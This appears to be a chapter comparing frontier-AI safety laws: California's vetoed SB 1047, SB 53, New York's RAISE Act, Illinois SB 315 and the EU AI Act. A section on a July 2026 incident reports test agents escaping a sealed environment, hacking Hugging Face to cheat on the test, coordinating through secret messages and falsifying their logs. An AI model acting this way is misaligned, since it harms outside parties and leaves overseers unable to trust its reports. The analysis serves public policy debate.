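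The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). The technology industry campaigned against it over the summer, and Wiener amended it heavily in August. The Assembly passed the amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9 the next day. (Wiener's press releases give the counts as 49 to 15 and 29 to 9.) Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the two thirds needed to override him. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists the bill as failed.

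### Which models and which harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed most duties on the developer of a "covered model", defined as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computation thresholds every year, while the dollar amounts could have changed only with inflation.

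The developer had to guard against "critical harm", which the bill defined by scale:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
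- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. The third item was close to the main worry of *Human Compatible*, that a capable machine will do damage nobody asked for. It also avoided creating the "electronic persons" that Russell ridiculed, because it used the criminal code to judge what the machine did but held the company responsible.

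### What developers would have had to do

The final text set these duties:

- Safety protocol: before training, the developer had to write down its protections, its tests for critical harm and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. It had to follow this protocol, put senior staff in charge of it, review it every year and publish a redacted copy.
- Full shutdown: also before training, the developer had to be able to stop the training run and every copy of the model under its control.
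- Testing and release: the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. If an "unreasonable risk" remained, it could not release the model or put it to use.
- Outside audit: from 2026, an independent auditor had to check compliance every year, and the developer had to publish a redacted report.
- Reports to the state: a senior officer had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a model acting without a user's request in a way that made critical harm more likely.
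- Whistleblowers: the developer could not silence or punish workers who warned the attorney general or the labor commissioner of an unreasonable risk. This applied even if the company had broken no law, and even if the model was too small for the other duties.

Throughout, the developer would have had to take reasonable care, the standard used in negligence law. A court would have considered the quality of the protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with other developers' protocols for similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, with no single factor being conclusive.

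Only the attorney general could sue over the safety duties. If a violation caused death, injury, or loss of property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

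The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model, and to keep the records for seven years. Russell had suggested a similar register of large training runs to the US Senate, but under the bill the cloud companies would have kept the records and the attorney general could have asked to see them.

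### What the August amendments removed

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the sponsoring groups, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Point | Before the amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" | Reasonable care |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, overseen by a Board of Frontier Models |
| Civil penalties | Available even if a violation had done no harm | Only for harm or an imminent threat |
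| Certifying compliance | Under penalty of perjury | A signed statement, subject to existing law on false documents |
| Safety protocol | Sent to the Division | Published with redactions |
| Fine-tuning | No permanent cost threshold | No duties below $10 million |

Legislators removed the new division but kept the Board of Frontier Models and expanded it from five members to nine. The board would have approved the agency's computation thresholds, auditor rules and safety guidance, but it would have had no power to approve or refuse a model.

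The change from assurance to care mattered more in practice. To give an assurance, a developer would have had to show some confidence that its model was not unreasonably dangerous. The amended standard concerned the developer's conduct instead, so it could show that it took care even if the model later did something nobody foresaw. Calvin gave this as the reason for the change, since models can behave unexpectedly. SB 1047 originally came close to having the same problem as AB 1064, the chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed a year later, but the amendment largely fixed this.

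### Russell's objection to his own kind of rule

In *Human Compatible*, Russell objected to a rule that AI must be safe and controllable, partly because those words had no precise meaning. SB 1047 avoided this half of his objection. It defined the disasters to prevent, in casualties and dollars, rather than a safe model, and relied on reasonable care, a standard courts apply to drugs and machinery without a general definition of safety.

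SB 1047's duties did not solve the problem that nobody knows how to make a powerful model controllable. If that is so, a careful developer can do little more than other careful developers do, and the bill directed courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of its peers. If every company's protocol were poor, a poor one would have looked normal, though a court could still have found the whole industry careless because the comparison was only one factor. The shutdown duty had a similar weakness. A developer could have met it with a switch that worked on its current model, but Russell's book is about machines capable enough to stop people from using the switch.

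The ban on release was stronger. A developer that found an unreasonable risk and could not reduce it would have had to keep the model off the market, which is what Russell had meant in 2023 by "so be it". But Russell wanted companies to convince a regulator, while under SB 1047 they would have judged their own models, with an auditor checking the procedure and the attorney general able to sue.

Russell nevertheless supported the bill. On 7 August 2024 he joined the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig in writing to Newsom and the legislature's leaders. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it required no licence or government permission, relied on companies' own risk assessments, and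 did not make developers strictly liable even for a catastrophe. They also argued that companies which dismissed the risks as science fiction should not mind being accountable for them. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company can think a disaster very unlikely and still want to avoid the audits and lawsuits.

The four professors later signed another letter calling SB 813, a 2025 bill, the "most responsive, well-designed model yet". Under that bill, private bodies approved by the state would have certified developers. Certification by outsiders is closer to the checks Russell had asked the Senate for than SB 1047 was.

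Tegmark's side of the campaign was more public. The Future of Life Institute (2024) paid for a full-page advertisement urging Newsom to "Sign SB1047 today". After the veto, its executive director, Aguirre (2024), said in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* that the bill would only have held the largest companies to safety testing they had already promised. He said the only reasonable interpretation of the lobbying was that the companies wanted to be "accountable to no one". That was not true of all of them. Anthropic criticised the early bill, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs.

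### The opponents' case and the replies

#### Open models

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work on image recognition helped start the current wave of AI, was the best-known academic opponent. In an opinion article for *Fortune*, Li (2024) objected mainly to holding developers responsible for other people's misuse of their models and to the shutdown requirement, which critics called a kill switch. Both objections apply most strongly to open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run and change them. A developer cannot recall published weights or know what a stranger will do with them. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, expected companies to stop releasing open models. Lofgren (2024) added that nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any moment.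 University researchers and small firms, which cannot afford to train such models themselves, would lose the most.

Wiener (2024) convincingly replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the shutdown duty covered only models in the developer's possession, and the final text confirms this. The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, which legislators added after Li's article appeared, also protected nearly all academic work on open models. The bill would not have covered even Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train.

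Concerns about misuse were harder to answer, because a developer would have had to consider before release how others might modify its model, and withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot later block a dangerous user or repair the safeguards in copies already downloaded, as a company that sells access can. The bill would therefore have discouraged open release once models became capable of helping with a mass-casualty attack, which its supporters regarded as the purpose. Lofgren agreed that the danger might one day justify such a restriction, but she cited a federal report from the previous month that recommended monitoring open models without restricting them.

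#### Evidence and the choice of target

More broadly, Lofgren complained that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". There were no standard tests to confirm whether a model could cause a critical harm, and the federal guidance that developers were supposed to use did not yet exist. She also wrote that the bill largely ignored existing harms, such as discrimination and sexual deepfakes.

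Wiener answered that waiting for complete standards would mean never legislating, and the final text only required developers to consider official guidance, not follow it. On present harms, he pointed to other bills then before the legislature, including AB 2655 and AB 2839, the election deepfake laws that Judge Mendez later ruled against. Lofgren's doubts about evidence were reasonable in 2024, but they are weaker now for cyberattacks, since the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 over that danger in June 2026.

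Four days after the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo, another California Democrat in Congress, wrote that the bill still should not pass (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They suggested controlling the physical tools that people need to make biological or nuclear weapons, wherever the instructions come from. This is probably a better defence against a homemade pathogen than any rule on software, but it would not prevent a cyberattack on a power grid, which requires only a computer. They also doubted that one state could keep a dangerous open model out, because a developer elsewhere could put it online. Wiener answered that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they trained the model. It would therefore have covered the large American companies, but not a foreign laboratory that did no business in the state.

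A coalition organised by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to any regulation of model development. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) called the bill "fundamentally flawed". Such critics want the law to punish the people who misuse AI. This makes sense for fraud or fake nudes, because police can find the offender and a court can compensate the victim. It works less well against someone willing to kill thousands of people, because a prison sentence may not deter them, and it does not help when a model does the damage without instructions.

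#### State or federal law

OpenAI argued that risks such as the spread of biological weapons are national security matters that belong to the federal government, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom opposing the bill, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it separately. LAist reports that Wiener agreed with the principle of federal responsibility and said he probably would not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had acted. He did not expect Congress to act, and it still has not.

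### The veto message

Newsom agreed with much of the supporters' case. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that California might have to act without Congress. On the first point he agreed with *Human Compatible*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the bill Newsom had vetoed was mainly a requirement to adopt safety protocols.

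Newsom vetoed the bill because it regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading.

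Governor Newsom was right that computation is an imperfect measure of a model's danger. A model trained only on genetic sequences may need far less than 10^26 operations and still be useful for designing a virus. The state agency could have lowered the computation threshold, but the statute itself set the $100 million minimum training cost, so no regulator could have extended the bill to a dangerous model that cost less. Three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, which scored close to the leading American models on many tests.

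Newsom's argument supports wider coverage, though, and he did not claim that the largest models were safe. A size threshold also has an advantage he did not discuss. Before training starts, when SB 1047's first duties would have begun, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will buy, but it cannot test a model's abilities until the model exists. Legislators who want precautions during training need a trigger they can apply in advance. Newsom's preferred alternative, judging a system's actual risks, depends on tests that Lofgren said did not exist, so the two objections are hard to reconcile.

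Newsom's point about context applies to some harms more than others. The risk of discrimination depends heavily on whether an AI model ranks job applicants or suggests recipes, and the EU's high-risk rules work on that basis. Context matters much less for the harms SB 1047 covered, because a model that can guide a user through making a pathogen is as dangerous in a homework app as in a laboratory. The bill also did not regulate basic functions as such. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers would have had no duties under it.

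### The working group's report

In place of the bill, Newsom asked a group of academics to propose guardrails for future legislation. Fortune (2024) identified Li as the group's leader and noted that her AI start-up had raised $230 million. Her co-leaders were Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute on international affairs. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

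The group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that independent researchers be able to test models without legal risk, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect reports of AI incidents. It did not endorse or oppose any particular bill. It called thresholds, the issue that had decided the veto, imperfect but necessary. It found computation useful for setting them, preferably together with other measures such as a model's effect on its users. It also reported that evidence of risks from biological and other weapons had grown since the March draft, which weakens the objection that the dangers SB 1047 addressed were hypothetical.

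The group's recommendations match several parts of SB 1047, including the published protocol, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but not its duty of reasonable care, its shutdown requirement or its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented his next bill, SB 53, as putting the group's advice into law. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

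## State frontier laws after the veto

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 1047 was stricter, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes, and would have held companies to a standard of reasonable care. SB 53 instead requires them to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same model, with most duties starting on 1 January 2027.

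### What SB 53 requires

California's *SB 53* covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one must publish a short report on release, report critical safety incidents and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has almost no revenue has only the lighter duties.

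Like SB 1047, SB 53 leaves out the small, specialised models that worried Newsom. It drops the $100 million training-cost threshold, keeps the computing threshold and adds the revenue test. In the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

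A catastrophic risk, under SB 53, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
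- evading the control of its developer or user.

Evading control is the subject of *Human Compatible*, and SB 1047 did not name it so directly. The main duties are these:

- Safety framework: a large developer must publish and follow a document on how it tests whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it uses and how it protects unreleased model weights. The document must also cover the risk that a model in use inside the company will get round human oversight. The developer must review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days.
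- Transparency report: when releasing a new or substantially modified model, any frontier developer must publish its intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part in them.
- Internal use: a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. The default is every three months, though the provision quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page lets a developer notify the office of another reasonable schedule.
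- Incident reports: a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Whistleblowers: a developer may not punish or silence employees who work on these risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the law. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

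Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). A company commits a violation if it fails to follow its own framework, though it chooses what the framework contains. It must explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous, but a lenient test is lawful if the company publishes and follows it.

Late amendments weakened the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company subject to the bill's main duties. They made the internal-use assessments confidential, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and excused misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith. They also narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to cover only events that cause harm.

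### New York

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have.

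Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators rewrite it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the amended act, which replaces much of the text with California's and drops the release ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

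New York's act still differs from California's in some ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will administer the act and can write rules under it. Large developers must register with the office. Registration was due to begin in November 2026, and the rest of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

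New York's office is the closest these state laws come to the rule-making agency that Russell asked the Senate for. It can fill in details that SB 53 leaves to each company. Registration falls short of the licence he wanted because the office does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

### Illinois, and two voluntary schemes in California

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It resembles the California and New York laws. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of internal-use risks, according to Illinois Senate Republicans (2026). Unlike the other two laws, it also requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 according to Latham & Watkins.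 The framework requirement also starts in 2028, according to Wilson Sonsini, while most other duties begin in 2027.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the auditor's job as checking compliance. Such an audit can catch a company that publishes a good framework and ignores it, but it is much less useful against a company that follows a poor one.

California returned to outside checks on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 lets independent verification organisations assess AI systems under the direction of the Government Operations Agency, which will set requirements for their expertise and methods. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says the framework is voluntary and starts on 1 January. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, according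 to CIO Dive. Neither law requires developers to hire a verifier or an auditor.

The version of SB 813 that Russell had praised would have had outside assessors certify developers. The signed law still provides for these assessors, but a company that expects a bad result has no reason to use them.

The table compares these laws with the bill that Newsom vetoed.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act as amended, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
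|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes, written before training | Yes | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 2028 |
| Reasonable care to prevent disasters | Yes | No | No | No |
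| No release if an unreasonable risk remains | Yes | No | No, removed by amendment | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | Yearly, from 2026 | No, but SB 813 offers voluntary assessment | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent, if there was harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

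### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was giving its own models a cybersecurity test, with agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) running in what was meant to be a sealed environment. OpenAI had relaxed the models' usual safeguards for the test, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The agents found a way onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI said the agents were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test.

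The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI announced it on 21 July and later invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to investigate. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left one another secret messages, that about 700 of them joined the attack, and that agents falsified parts of their activity logs. METR's account covers only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. METR also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, so its report cannot settle whether the company was careless.

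SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and only one of them plausibly fits.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did it happen in July? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals model weights without permission, and this causes death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm | No, the known damage is far below $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
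| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Falsified logs look like deception aimed at monitoring. The law's exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to bring out deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking skill. Mission Local describes the law more narrowly, as covering only incidents outside an evaluation. The last condition is harder to meet. A lawyer for the state could argue that hundreds of agents jointly breaking into a company, unasked, show a greater risk of a disastrous cyberattack. OpenAI's lawyer could answer that the agents were trying to get a test score and did no damage on that scale.

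State officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office did not change its position after METR published the evidence about the logs, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

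On the state's reading, OpenAI did not have to report the attack. The public learned of it from the two companies. OpenAI may have sent the office a report anyway, but SB 53 keeps such reports out of public records. The office will publish its first anonymised totals in 2027.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, which SB 53 replaced, would have covered the July attack. That seems right, because SB 1047 treated a model acting without a user's request as reportable if this made critical harm more likely, and did not require an injury. The earlier draft of SB 53 might also have covered the attack, since late amendments added a harm requirement to some categories.

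In August, OpenAI itself proposed broadening SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That wording closely fits the July attack, but it might not cover a future attack in which agents disable a hospital's computers without reading any files.

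Three years after Russell asked for a kill switch on systems that break into other computers, such a system existed. No state law required its developer to report what the system had done or to be able to switch it off.

### Alleged violations so far

A watchdog group, the Midas Project, made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026. OpenAI had promised in its framework to apply extra safeguards against deception and sabotage to any model with high cybersecurity risk. It put GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in that category, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had released it without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). It said the safeguards applied only if the model could also work by itself for long periods.

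The dispute exposes a weakness in the law. A company that must follow its own published rules has a reason to write them loosely, because a vague promise is hard to break. New York's regulator could address this with rules on what a framework must specify. California has no agency with comparable power, so a court would have to decide what an ambiguous framework meant.

After the July attack, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both far older than SB 53.

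Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had been escaping for weeks. He says the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and he counts 80 known incidents. He wants a court to order secure testing and better monitoring and to take away any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The allegations have not yet gone to trial.

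The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). That is far below SB 53's maximum, but courts can find many violations in one course of conduct. A nuisance claim also lets a judge order changes to how a company works, while SB 53 provides only for penalties. SB 53 might still have supported a claim, since a company that breaks its own framework violates the law even if nobody is hurt. Unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53 indirectly.

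There seems to be no public account of how well each company's framework meets the statute, and SB 53 does not assign any agency to grade them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Her remark suggests that legislators have little information about compliance, but it is not evidence that companies are breaking the law.

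### Is disclosure enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year matched this expectation, as a watchdog raised the Codex complaint and Hugging Face discovered the July attack.

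Supporters argue that companies hold most of the expertise and that government does not yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. They think the state should first make companies explain their practices and then legislate on the evidence. Brookings describes SB 53 in these terms, as does *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that calls the law a "critical first step" but recommends that California collect more information on serious incidents. Not all of these writers are disinterested. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the working group whose advice SB 53 follows, and he has since joined Anthropic.

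Their argument deserves weight because it answers the doubt Russell had in 2019. SB 53 requires companies to provide information that might eventually make it possible to define safety, without requiring anyone to define or achieve it. As a way of gathering that information, though, its incident reporting failed its first serious test. The most alarming loss of control yet disclosed did not lead to a mandatory report, and the best evidence came from an investigation whose limits OpenAI had negotiated.

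Publication has still had some effect. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because the company had published a promise, and Bonta's lawsuit is also based on a gap between OpenAI's assurances and its conduct. Illinois added compulsory audits within ten months of Newsom's signature, which is how a first step should work. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation sponsored both Californian bills, thinks the state lost time by starting with that step. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have allowed work on mandatory audits to begin earlier and required companies to take extra measures against incidents like the one in July. The audits might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment.

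Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote the state laws, went beyond them in September 2026 by calling on the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. They expected the technology to move faster than government.

Legislators could fix the incident definition with a few lines of text. Adding a duty of care would be harder, because Newsom vetoed a bill that included one and Hochul's amendments removed a similar rule. According to SB 53's own findings, collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", but the law does not require it. A developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it complies with all three state laws, however dangerous its model is.

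## EU supervision of the most capable models

The AI Act goes further than the state frontier laws by requiring developers of the most capable models to reduce the risks they find, as well as describe them, and by letting the European Commission order a dangerous model off the market. Neither rule was in the Commission's original proposal, which did not address such models.

### How general-purpose models entered the Act

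The April 2021 proposal classified AI by its intended purpose, but a model that could both rank job applicants and filter spam had no single purpose. If a company built such a model into a hiring tool, the duties fell on that company, not the model's developer.

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute began lobbying to close this gap the same year. It argued that small European firms would be held responsible for faults that only the model's developer could find and fix. The institute was asking for binding rules four years after Tegmark had described the debate over regulation in *Life 3.0* without taking a side.

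At first the member states did the opposite, circulating a draft in late 2021 that largely exempted general-purpose systems. By December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out, they had agreed to apply some of the high-risk rules to these systems, with the details to follow. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a separate set of duties for what it called foundation models. The institute had raised the problem before most politicians had heard of it, but the release of ChatGPT probably persuaded more of them than any lobbyist did.

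In November 2023, weeks before the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules on the models themselves. They wanted to regulate uses of AI and have developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties for violations. The French and German governments hoped that two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, would compete with American companies. Both firms had lobbied against the rules.

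Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December. They kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and added heavier ones for the most capable. The codes that the three governments wanted became a way of showing compliance with the law, which is enforced with fines.

### Articles 51 to 55

The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities that could do significant harm across the EU, for example to public health or security, and spread through the many products built on one model. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that, under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold,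 on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers.

The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the EU sets no minimum revenue. Llama 3.1, which SB 1047 would not have covered, is well above the EU threshold. The EU's power to designate smaller models partly addresses Newsom's objection that size is a poor measure of danger. But a designated model must still be general-purpose, so a program trained only on genetic sequences would probably escape both the EU and American rules.

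Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets the threshold or will meet it. The provider may argue that the model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to supply technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Open-source developers may skip the documentation unless their model has systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

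*Article 55* adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- Evaluation: the provider tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- Risk mitigation: the provider assesses and reduces systemic risks, whether they come from developing the model, selling it or using it.
- Incident reports: the provider records serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, without undue delay.
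- Security: the provider protects the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

The Act doesn't define how much risk is acceptable, so its duty to mitigate risk has much the same gap as the rule on safe and controllable AI that Russell dismissed in 2019.

### The Code of Practice

The Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to show providers how to comply. Independent experts wrote it, among them Yoshua Bengio, who had joined Russell in supporting SB 1047. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright, and a longer one on safety and security that concerns only models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to:

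- send the AI Office a safety framework, and a report on each model by the time of its release
- assess four dangers for every model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation
- define in advance the level of risk they will accept, and continue to develop, release or use a model only if its risks stay within that level
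- have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find a qualified evaluator
- report incidents within fixed periods, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to health or property.

The promise about acceptable risk is the closest thing now in force to the release ban that Newsom vetoed and Hochul's amendments removed. It is weaker than that ban because the company chooses what level of risk is acceptable, as it does under SB 53. In the EU, however, the AI Office can find that level inadequate under Article 55 itself.

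The signatories of the code include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign must still comply with Articles 53 and 55 and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means.

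### The first information requests

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now request information and, if the answers are insufficient, test the model. It can then order the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider for breaking the rules or refusing access, up to the limits of the Act's middle band of fines. In 2023 Russell asked the US Senate to have systems that break the rules removed from the market, a power the EU has enacted but not yet used.

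The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on the 26th. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models were asked about safety and about twenty were asked about copyright and training data. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

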